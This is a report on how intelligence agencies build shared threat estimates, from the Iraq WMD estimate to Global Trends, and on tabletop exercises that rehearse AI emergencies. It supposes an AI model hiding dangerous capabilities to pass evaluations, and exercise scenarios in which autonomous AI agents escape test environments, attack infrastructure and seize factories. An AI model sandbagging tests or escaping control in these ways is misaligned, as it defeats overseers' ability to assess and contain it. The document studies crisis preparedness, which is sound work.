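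Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026. This time the disease was caused by a bacterium (EMPHNET, *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies*), and more than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas took part (WHO, 2026). The organisers built on recommendations countries made after the first round. Changing the disease each time is an easy way to keep people from planning for only one scenario.

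The participants' findings are more useful than Ryan's praise. In PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity*, an official from Paraguay's health ministry said that the region needed earlier public warnings and more consistent surveillance in local communities, and that both would take political will and sustained funding. An after-action report will include recommendations for each country, but the WHO cannot make countries act on them.

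## Intelligence estimates and long-range foresight

The UK's four governments planned for pandemics using the same mistaken threat picture, partly because three of them had taken it from the fourth. Intelligence agencies argue over a joint text line by line, and an agency that still disagrees can put its dissent in writing, which should prevent this kind of error. American agencies have worked this way since the 1950s, but their joint estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 was still almost entirely wrong.

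### How agencies write one estimate

The National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative joint document in American intelligence. The National Intelligence Council, a small body of senior analysts who serve all the agencies, manages the drafting. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the steps. A member of Congress, a military commander or an executive branch official requests an estimate. The council writes terms of reference that fix the question, and one of its officers oversees a draft. Specialists in each agency comment on the draft, then agency representatives meet to argue over the text. A representative who can't persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote. Outside experts read the result before the heads of the agencies approve it. The process typically takes three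 to six months.

Sherman Kent, who ran the US estimates system from 1952 to 1967, stressed that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider group of intelligence agencies. The heads of the other agencies could try to persuade the director or record their dissent, but they couldn't outvote him. This should reduce the temptation to look for wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

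Agencies also attach low, moderate or high confidence to their judgements. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and is separate from probability, though readers easily confuse the two. For example, someone who has examined a coin closely can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The WMD Commission was a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. Its *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, criticises the agencies for not explaining their confidence levels well.

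### The estimate of October 2002

On 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war against Iraq, Senator Richard Durbin asked for an estimate of the country's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence Council circulated a draft on 23 September, held one all-day meeting on the 25th and had the final text approved and printed on 1 October. It did not send the draft to outside readers. Its vice-chairman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody had different views.

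The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. The agencies had been right about little except that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

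Analysts had reason to assume that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It had used chemical weapons in the past, and before the Gulf War of 1991 it had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service suspected. UN inspectors had left in 1998. Having been fooled once, analysts were determined not to be fooled again. According to the WMD Commission, their hypothesis hardened into a presumption, and they came to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them of that.

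Under this presumption, analysts treated evidence that the weapons did not exist as evidence of Iraqi deception. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no biological weapons work at a suspect vaccine institute, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, but analysts did not know how much it had grown, so when they saw more activity in the pictures, they concluded that Iraq was doing more.

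The claim that Iraq had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, much of it added in the past year, rested partly on a chain of inferences. Analysts took a certain type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, the trucks' movements as a sign that Iraq was distributing the weapons, and the distribution as a sign of new production. The Senate Intelligence Committee calls this "layering". If each of three such steps has a 70 per cent chance of being right given the one before, all three are right only about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The agencies wrote down the conclusion without carrying forward the doubts about each step.

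People who test AI models face the same problem. A model that passes a test for dangerous abilities may lack them or may be hiding them. If evaluators treat every pass as a sign of hiding, no result can change their minds, but if they never consider the possibility, a deceptive model will pass. A lab and an agency that share a scenario about deceptive models could agree before the test which results would count as evidence against that scenario.

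### Two dissents and an apparent majority

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, which has the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be bodies for small artillery rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research agreed with Energy.

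The facts to settle this were available. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those Iraq had used in its 81-millimetre rockets and declared to inspectors in 1996. The army's conventional weapons experts told the CIA that the tubes would make poor rockets, but they didn't know the dimensions of those Iraqi rockets. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee.

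Both dissenting agencies recorded their views in the estimate, so the procedure worked as designed. But the way the agencies added up their opinions hid how little they agreed on. Four of them did "all-source" analysis, meaning that they weighed every kind of evidence. The other agencies in the majority mainly collected intercepts or satellite images. This is how the four answered three questions:

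| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | No |
| **In favour** | **2 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

Three of the four agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but no single reason for that conclusion had majority support. The CIA would not have reached it without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes and relied on weaker evidence, including a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The other agencies gave that report little weight, and the documents behind it turned out to be forgeries. An Energy analyst later admitted to the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say,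 just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme.

A lab and a security agency could agree that a model is too dangerous to release, the lab because of its own tests and the agency because of a report about possible theft, while each privately considers the other's evidence worthless. Their agreement would then give a false impression of consensus. A joint threat picture should therefore record each organisation's reasons and what it would conclude if its main reason no longer held.

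The dissents had even less effect on people outside the discussions. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he first heard of the dispute over the tubes while the estimate was being prepared, though agencies had been arguing about it since spring 2001. On 4 October 2002 the council published an unclassified version for Congress and the public. Its staff had removed phrases such as "we judge", for what the responsible officer called stylistic reasons, which turned several opinions into statements of fact. The public version said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's nuclear experts. It also left out the doubts of air force intelligence, which knew most about drones, that Iraq was building them to spread germs.

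Officials left dissenters unnamed because they feared revealing to Iraq which cover stories American analysts found believable. Labs would have similar reasons to keep their doubts about safeguards out of a public scenario. But officials can say that the leading experts on a question disagree without revealing every technical detail.

### One source that looked like several

US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, mainly because they believed it was making germs in mobile laboratories. Most of the evidence for the laboratories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who was talking to a foreign intelligence service. That service would not let the Americans question him. It passed its notes to the Pentagon's intelligence collectors, who sent out almost 100 reports from them between January 2000 and September 2001. The collectors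 thought their job was to pass on the information and that analysts should judge whether he was truthful. The analysts found his technical details plausible, but that didn't show he had seen what he described.

Three other people each gave one report that seemed to confirm his story. One of them retracted it after the war. Another had come through an Iraqi exile group, and the Pentagon's collectors had warned colleagues in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the collectors never withdrew his report, so analysts began using it again two months later.

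Repetition made the intelligence seem more certain. The president received short daily articles on the subject, and a series of them looked like repeated confirmation even when they all came from one source. Chemical weapons experts had been coming to believe that Iraq had few such weapons, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. Allied services also exchanged reports without identifying their sources, so several governments could agree without knowing that they were all relying on the same man. The WMD Commission calls this groupthink on an international scale.

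Reports from AI testing bodies could also make one finding look like several. A lab might find a weakness in a model and tell the American testing centre, which tells its British counterpart. If the British centre then mentions the weakness in a joint scenario, a reader may count three findings. A common reference number for each original test would prevent this without revealing who ran the test.

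### The same loss of caveats in London

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the main departments, made many of the same mistakes. Its assessments were the main basis for a dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the assessments for five months and reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that the dossier had not clearly conveyed the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about how thin the evidence was, so readers would have thought the intelligence firmer than it was.

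Butler's committee also detected an over-reaction to past errors. British officials had underestimated Iraq before 1991, and afterwards they tended towards worst-case estimates, which could lose their caveats and become the prevailing wisdom. Something very similar happened with the worst-case influenza scenario.

### Was it groupthink?

The Senate Intelligence Committee, citing Irving Janis, blamed "group think" and listed the symptoms it saw, including pressure to conform and a failure to consider alternatives. It noted that the agencies had ways to challenge assumptions, such as red teams and devil's advocates, but that nobody had used them on the central question of whether Iraq had the weapons at all.

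Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who had written the CIA's own post-mortem on the Iranian revolution, thought this diagnosis was wrong. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he pointed out that Janis's theory concerns small, close-knit groups, whereas the analysts of Iraq worked in rival agencies that argued about the tubes for more than a year. Intelligence services in countries whose governments opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons. Jervis's simpler explanation was that the belief was very plausible. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years at enormous cost, which seemed to make no sense if he had nothing to hide.

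Jervis argues that better methods would have made the analysts less certain but would not have led them to the opposite answer. The WMD Commission takes a similar view. It thinks that considering Saddam's political situation would probably not have changed the judgements, but would at least have made the truth a possibility. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Saddam had wanted relief from sanctions while still looking strong to his enemies.

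Jervis's other case shows the same kind of reasoning. In 1978 CIA analysts expected the shah of Iran to crack down if the protests became really dangerous, so they took his restraint as a sign that the protests were not that dangerous. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of the book, calls this a "logic-trap" but agrees with Jervis that revolutions are very hard to predict anyway.

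I find Jervis's case persuasive on the main point, but the tubes don't fit it as well.

The CIA passed up facts it could have obtained with a phone call, which was a failure of method. The right remedy depends on what caused the failure. Janis's advice, such as having the leader speak last, improves discussion within a group, but it helps much less when everyone arrives with the same assumption.

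Political pressure is the other rival explanation. Both American inquiries found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but a January 2004 Carnegie report, excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The inquiries relied heavily on asking analysts, who might not notice or admit such influence. Analysts did tell the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so the coming war could affect the estimate without anyone giving an order.

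Jervis also objected that the inquiries had no comparison cases. Analysts may well rely on the same plausible assumptions and second-hand sources when they turn out to be right, but legislatures don't spend a year investigating correct estimates. The Iraq inquiries had unusually wide access, including 30,000 pages of documents in the Senate's case, so they are good evidence of what happened, but they can't show how often the same habits lead to error. Secrecy also limits them, since the White House refused to show the senators the president's daily briefs.

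### Global Trends

An intelligence estimate covers a specific question about a particular country or danger. The National Intelligence Council also wrote Global Trends, a public report on the next 15 to 20 years, published about every four years from 1997. The reports were the closest thing the United States had to a shared set of long-range scenarios, and governments and universities around the world read them.

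The council's method changed over time. For the edition looking ahead to 2020, it held conferences on several continents and wrote fictional scenarios, including one in which a new caliphate challenged the international order. For the 2017 edition, its staff consulted about 2,500 people in some 35 countries. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, began with slow, fairly predictable forces, such as ageing populations, and then considered how societies and states might respond. Its five scenarios, which range from a revival of democracies to a world split into self-sufficient blocs, differ in how severe the world's shared problems become, how countries and other groups deal with each other, and what governments put first.

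Before writing the edition for 2030, the council commissioned an academic review of the four earlier ones. The reviewers found that the reports mostly got the direction of change right, with China rising and Russia declining, but repeatedly underestimated its speed. They also wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks. Underestimating speed would matter a good deal in scenarios about AI, and the OECD's scenarios for 2030 seem to do the same.

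The reports' best-known success is the 2008 edition's warning that a new and highly contagious respiratory disease might emerge in a place such as China before 2025. The warning was public, but the US government was still badly prepared in 2020. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study of eight countries for the UK government, notes that many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a risk without governments acting on them. The study found that officials valued foresight, but that its direct effect on policy was hard to show. The people interviewed worked in the field, so they would be more likely than most to see its value.

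In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the National Intelligence Council that wrote Global Trends. The closure was part of a reorganisation that would cut her office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, by more than 40 per cent (ODNI, 2025). Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) quotes her letter to staff, in which she accused the group and an advisory council of having "operated as hubs for injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that her team had reviewed a finished draft of the 2025 report and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda. Former officials told The New York Times that the draft's treatment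 of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts while the draft is secret. Paul Pillar, a critic who was the intelligence officer responsible for the 2002 public paper on Iraq, writes in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that Gabbard killed the report and laid off the staff who produced it. Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025) describes how the reorganisation moved the work of other offices into the National Intelligence Council. The council can therefore still write long-range papers, but it has lost the staff whose main job this was. A shared scenario set that depends on one government office can disappear quickly, which is an argument for having several institutions maintain it.

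### The Sigma games: a good picture that changed nothing

In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, ran two war games about Vietnam called Sigma I and Sigma II. Officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and the White House took part. One team played the United States and another played North Vietnam, while a control group decided what happened after each move. The September players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force.

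Sigma II tested an idea popular in Washington, that gradually heavier bombing would make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgents in the South. In the game, the North Vietnamese team instead sent more soldiers south and attacked American bases. The American team used up its list of targets, sent ground troops and was still not winning, and support at home began to fall. In March 1965, six months after the game, President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign and marines landed at Da Nang. By the end of the year about 184,000 American troops were in Vietnam.

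H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian who later became national security adviser, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that senior officials ignored the war game's results. One plausible reason is that LeMay thought the game understated what heavy bombing could do, and since Americans played the North Vietnamese, nobody could prove him wrong. Playing the game together therefore did not necessarily lead the players to the same conclusions. Another plausible reason is that the game showed a plan would probably fail but offered no alternative that Johnson could accept, since withdrawing meant losing South Vietnam. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises Jervis's view that presidents want to hear that one option is clearly better than the rest, because they need to sell their policies and to sleep at night.

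People remember the Sigma war game because its prediction came true. The Pentagon ran many other games in those years, and if some of them predicted disasters that never came, officials had reason to treat Sigma's result with caution. Still, the case shows that a vivid exercise may not change a decision by itself. Before senior people at a lab rehearse a release that goes badly, they need to decide what result would delay the real one.

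### Do the techniques against false consensus work?

After Iraq, Congress required the agencies to make more use of alternative analysis. They already had a set of "structured analytic techniques", which include devil's advocates, red teams, alternative scenarios and a method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised ACH to stop analysts from looking only for support for their favourite theory. They list every hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it wins. Applied to the aluminium tubes, with facts from the WMD Commission, the table might look like this:

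| Evidence | Tubes are for centrifuges | Tubes are for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq could use them in centrifuges after modifying them | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq says they are for rockets | Fits, as a cover story | Fits |
| They match the tubes in Iraq's existing rockets | Fits badly | Fits |
| Iraq wants enough for over 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking a first bomb has run | Fits badly | Fits |
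| The specifications are stricter than rockets seem to need, but looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges | Fits badly | Fits badly |

The table supports the rocket theory, and the facts the CIA emphasised, in the top two rows, don't help to decide between the theories. But the army's experts didn't know about the match with existing rockets, so in September 2002 they would have marked the third row the other way. The technique helps people to weigh the facts they have and perhaps to notice which ones they lack.

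*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that U.S. intelligence agencies had made little effort to check whether these techniques improved analysis. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. This can help agencies avoid surprise, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate.

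Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that the techniques have two design faults. The first is that they treat each bias as if it ran in only one direction. A method that makes overconfident analysts more cautious will also make cautious analysts too cautious. Correcting for the opposite error may have led the agencies that underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 to overestimate them in 2002. The second fault is that the techniques ignore noise, the random variation between people who judge the same evidence. Splitting one judgement into thirty smaller ones can add noise, because analysts may be inconsistent in each.

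Trials of ACH have mostly been disappointing:

- Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced the tendency to favour an initial theory, but only among people with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.
- Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task with a known answer. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent.
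- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used ACH were slightly *less* accurate than colleagues who used no particular method.

The last two papers share authors and a similar design, so together they are little more than one test. The analysts also worked alone and briefly on an artificial problem, whereas real teams spend months on a question and can look for missing facts. ACH might be more useful for showing colleagues where they disagree than for improving one person's probability estimates, but nobody seems to have tested that properly.

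Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. A lab, a regulator and an agency could do this in an afternoon. The adjustment would also correct the inflated probabilities that Tetlock found after scenario exercises. But averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares, so it would have helped little with Iraq.

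Red teams and devil's advocates have even less direct evidence behind them outside the laboratory. Outsiders do not always balance a consensus. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet intentions and forces. Most of its members were already hawkish, and their estimate was more alarming than the CIA's. Much of it turned out to be exaggerated. The WMD Commission recommended contrarian groups with a "license" to be troublesome, but insisted that they must not only argue for a harder line. It also thought such groups were at best an incomplete solution, because analysts have to test alternatives while they weigh each piece of evidence, before they reach a judgement.

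### Keeping the dissent in the document

The agencies that dissented from the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons were closer to the truth than the majority on the questions where they dissented. They had expertise, their own access to the evidence and managers who let them disagree, and they didn't need a special technique. That makes recorded dissent look better than the alternatives, but this is a single case, and nobody has published a count of how often dissenting footnotes turn out to be right.

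The agencies have since become better at telling the public about disagreement. Their 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme explained what its confidence levels meant. In 2021 they published a summary of their views on the origin of Covid-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the virus had probably passed naturally from animals to people. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory accident was more likely, and others could not decide. Many readers found this unsatisfying, but unlike readers of the Iraq paper, they could see how weak the evidence was.

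Like an intelligence estimate, a joint AI scenario could include dissents, each with the organisation's name, its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind. Labs and agencies can plan together even if some doubt that thieves will steal a model next year, but the plan isn't ready until they agree on response roles, such as which agency will take the lab's call.

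## AI crisis exercises and the plans that came out of them

Since 2024, governments, research institutes and AI companies have been rehearsing AI emergencies. A few exercises included both labs and security agencies. More often, each rehearsed without the other, and the main written result was a list of plans that still needed to be written.

### CISA's two exercises and its playbook

In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and helps companies and public bodies protect their computer systems. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, and from the FBI, the NSA,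 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the defence and justice departments. The participant list doesn't include Anthropic, Google or any regulator with authority over AI, though it ends with unnamed "other leading technology firms".

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership through which CISA plans with industry, ran an exercise in which participants responded to a fictional attack on an important AI system and practised passing information between organisations. JCDC's associate director, Clayton Romans, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that the main benefit was that CISA learned whom to contact at the companies when something goes wrong, and the companies learned whom to contact in government. This benefit is modest, but research on teams links this kind of knowledge to better performance.

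CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook. About 150 specialists contributed to the two exercises. CISA has said little about where participants disagreed, and its press releases mostly quote companies that were pleased to have taken part.

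CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It covers how companies can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what CISA may do with the reports. Neither part is binding. The playbook explains how a lab can report a break-in, but not who could order a model offline or which agency would lead if two wanted to. Companies that share information this way also rely on a 2015 law that shields them from lawsuits over it, and Congress let that law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

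CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but has since moved the announcement to an archive of material that may no longer reflect current policy. In October 2026 the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). In its new strategic plan, it promises deeper partnerships and sets a year-long timetable for reviewing what it can do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The JCDC is part of CISA, so its work on AI presumably depends on how that review goes.

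CISA, which rehearsed an AI incident with OpenAI and Microsoft, also has no seat on the White House AI task force now in charge of the subject, which Jay Clayton leads. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that without CISA the group could have trouble working with the companies that run power, water and other essential services. The contacts in a plan go out of date fastest, because they are lost when the people who made them leave.

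### Robot Insurgency: one attack and three incompatible responses

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the same few AI scenarios many times with different participants. Its "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours and need no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis, receive news that usually makes it worse, and discuss it again.

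*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercise runs that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second turn is set a week later, when officials learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they aren't communicating with anybody.

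What participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What it would mean for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would be a desirable member |
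| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks everywhere before the agent spreads | Rapid cooperation would be essential |

Participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for help with a runaway AI. They disagreed even though they all had the same briefing, so a shared scenario doesn't guarantee agreement about the threat. The organisers settled the argument by announcing the answer in the second turn. In a real attack, finding the answer could take much longer, and one of the responses might already be under way by then.

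Participants agreed more about measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run they also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively and thought the government was bad at this. Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, participants in all four runs called international cooperation, including with China, vital and suggested opening a back channel before any such crisis. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, but others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment that the response needed.

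The organisers' report on the exercise lists seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. The "playbooks" are subjects on which participants wanted a plan, such as rules of engagement for an AI opponent, and they do not yet assign anyone a role.

### Who was in the room

The people most likely to know whether a rogue model was behind such an attack would work at the lab that built it. Participants said as much when they pointed out that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and that the government might need a quick way to work with the labs. RAND's own figures show who made that point:

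| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

The participant breakdown has no category for lab employees. RAND recruited from government departments, the intelligence agencies, universities and think tanks, and two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts. Only one of the twelve players in the third run was a current or former government employee, while all the players in the fourth were. Smith and colleagues report in how many runs each point came up, but not whether officials and analysts differed in their views. The fourth run is probably more useful than the third for a plan that officials would have to carry out.

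The evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests. Notetakers focused on issues, capabilities and playbooks, and RAND's analysts later picked out the ones that seemed important. Any group that spends two hours on a catastrophe it can't handle will list capabilities it wants. The researchers also say they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI, which partly explains why participants agreed in the second turn that a rogue AI is a serious danger. Some of the funding came from philanthropies and donors with a long-standing interest in AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings. The sponsor problem that Cairns and colleagues found in local government applies here in a mild form.

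### Other scenarios in the series

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who worried most about the safety of humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, depending on what each meant by "AGI".

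People in a real meeting could easily miss this kind of false consensus, because they could all agree that "a company has achieved AGI" while half of them thought the president had days to act and the other half thought years.

Viral Uplift is the largest set of runs in the series so far, with ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that the recommendations again depended on judgements the scenario left open. These included whether AI had fundamentally changed the threat from biological weapons or only made it somewhat worse, and whether governments should restrict the models or go after the people who would misuse them. Participants' top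 priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which makes sense whichever answers are right.

The 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and "subject-matter experts". A biosecurity specialist from a lab might have been among the experts, but the labs weren't a party in their own right. A lab would have a lot to say about whether to restrict its models, and an agreement reached without it could fail as soon as its lawyers objected.

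Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated negotiation between the United States and China. Players could not negotiate with the other country until they had a unified position at home. They also noticed that the best time for diplomacy may be when the United States has a technological advantage, since China then has the most to gain from talking.

### Fictional labs in Washington and Europe

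Some exercises centre on an AI lab but have participants play governments. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran one at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The players received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier lab might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) mentions roles including the CIA, the State Department and China.

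One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and that writing one to cover every possible threat seemed impossible. The institute intended to use what it learned in its research on loss of control. Huang's second point is a fair objection to writing a plan for each scenario, but it matters less for assigning roles. A lab and an agency can agree on a phone number and on who may cut off a data centre without listing every possible disaster.

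The best evidence on triggers comes from sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players act as cabinet members and must decide how to respond, and their government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes the model. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, which removes any leverage the government had over the first company.

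The officials had no agreed threshold at which a run of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also could not test the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, and the developer had a strong incentive to play that risk down. Participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance, technical expertise of their own, and rules on what developers must tell governments. They suggested that public funding and procurement contracts would give governments leverage to get that information.

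However, funding the developer could also make ministers reluctant to act against FlowGPT, because they would be admitting a failure of their own and damaging a national asset. Japan's nuclear regulators were in a similar position before Fukushima. Countries with a favoured AI company should probably decide in advance who may act against it, and preferably choose someone other than the person who announced its funding.

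The officials debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. They found it easier to agree that specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a general warning or silence.

The same issues dominated in all three countries, which is encouraging, but the three sessions had the same organisers and scenario. The scenario was based on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stephen Clare worked on both. Officials in Berlin, The Hague and Paris may have got their shared view of the threats from one source, as the governments of the UK did with influenza. The participants were national policymakers, so a follow-up exercise ought to include the EU AI Office, which would have legal powers over a developer like the one behind FlowGPT.

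Agreeing on a threshold could also be hard. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action. Labs' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities also differ considerably, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. This strengthens the case for letting one body declare an AI emergency on everyone's behalf.

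### What the labs rehearse

The labs have been preparing too, mostly in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They expected a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of AI agents escaping from a lab's test environment or someone misusing a model that is already available. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

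The planning Curi describes is mainly political. Executives expect a public revolt and a fight over blame, and assume that Democrats in Congress will move quickly to shut AI down. They know that regulation can't pass now but want to shape the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster, so much of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. OpenAI replied that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

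These reports rest largely on private conversations with one political journalist, who will hear most about politics. The labs surely have engineers who practise containing a model as well. Executives and RAND's exercise designers already picture the threat in fairly similar ways, as an attack on essential services in which AI agents may have acted alone. But government officials practised working out who did it and what to switch off, while the executives practised what to tell Congress afterwards. In the European exercise, ministers had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, and a company that has prepared mainly for the blame will be careful about what it discloses.

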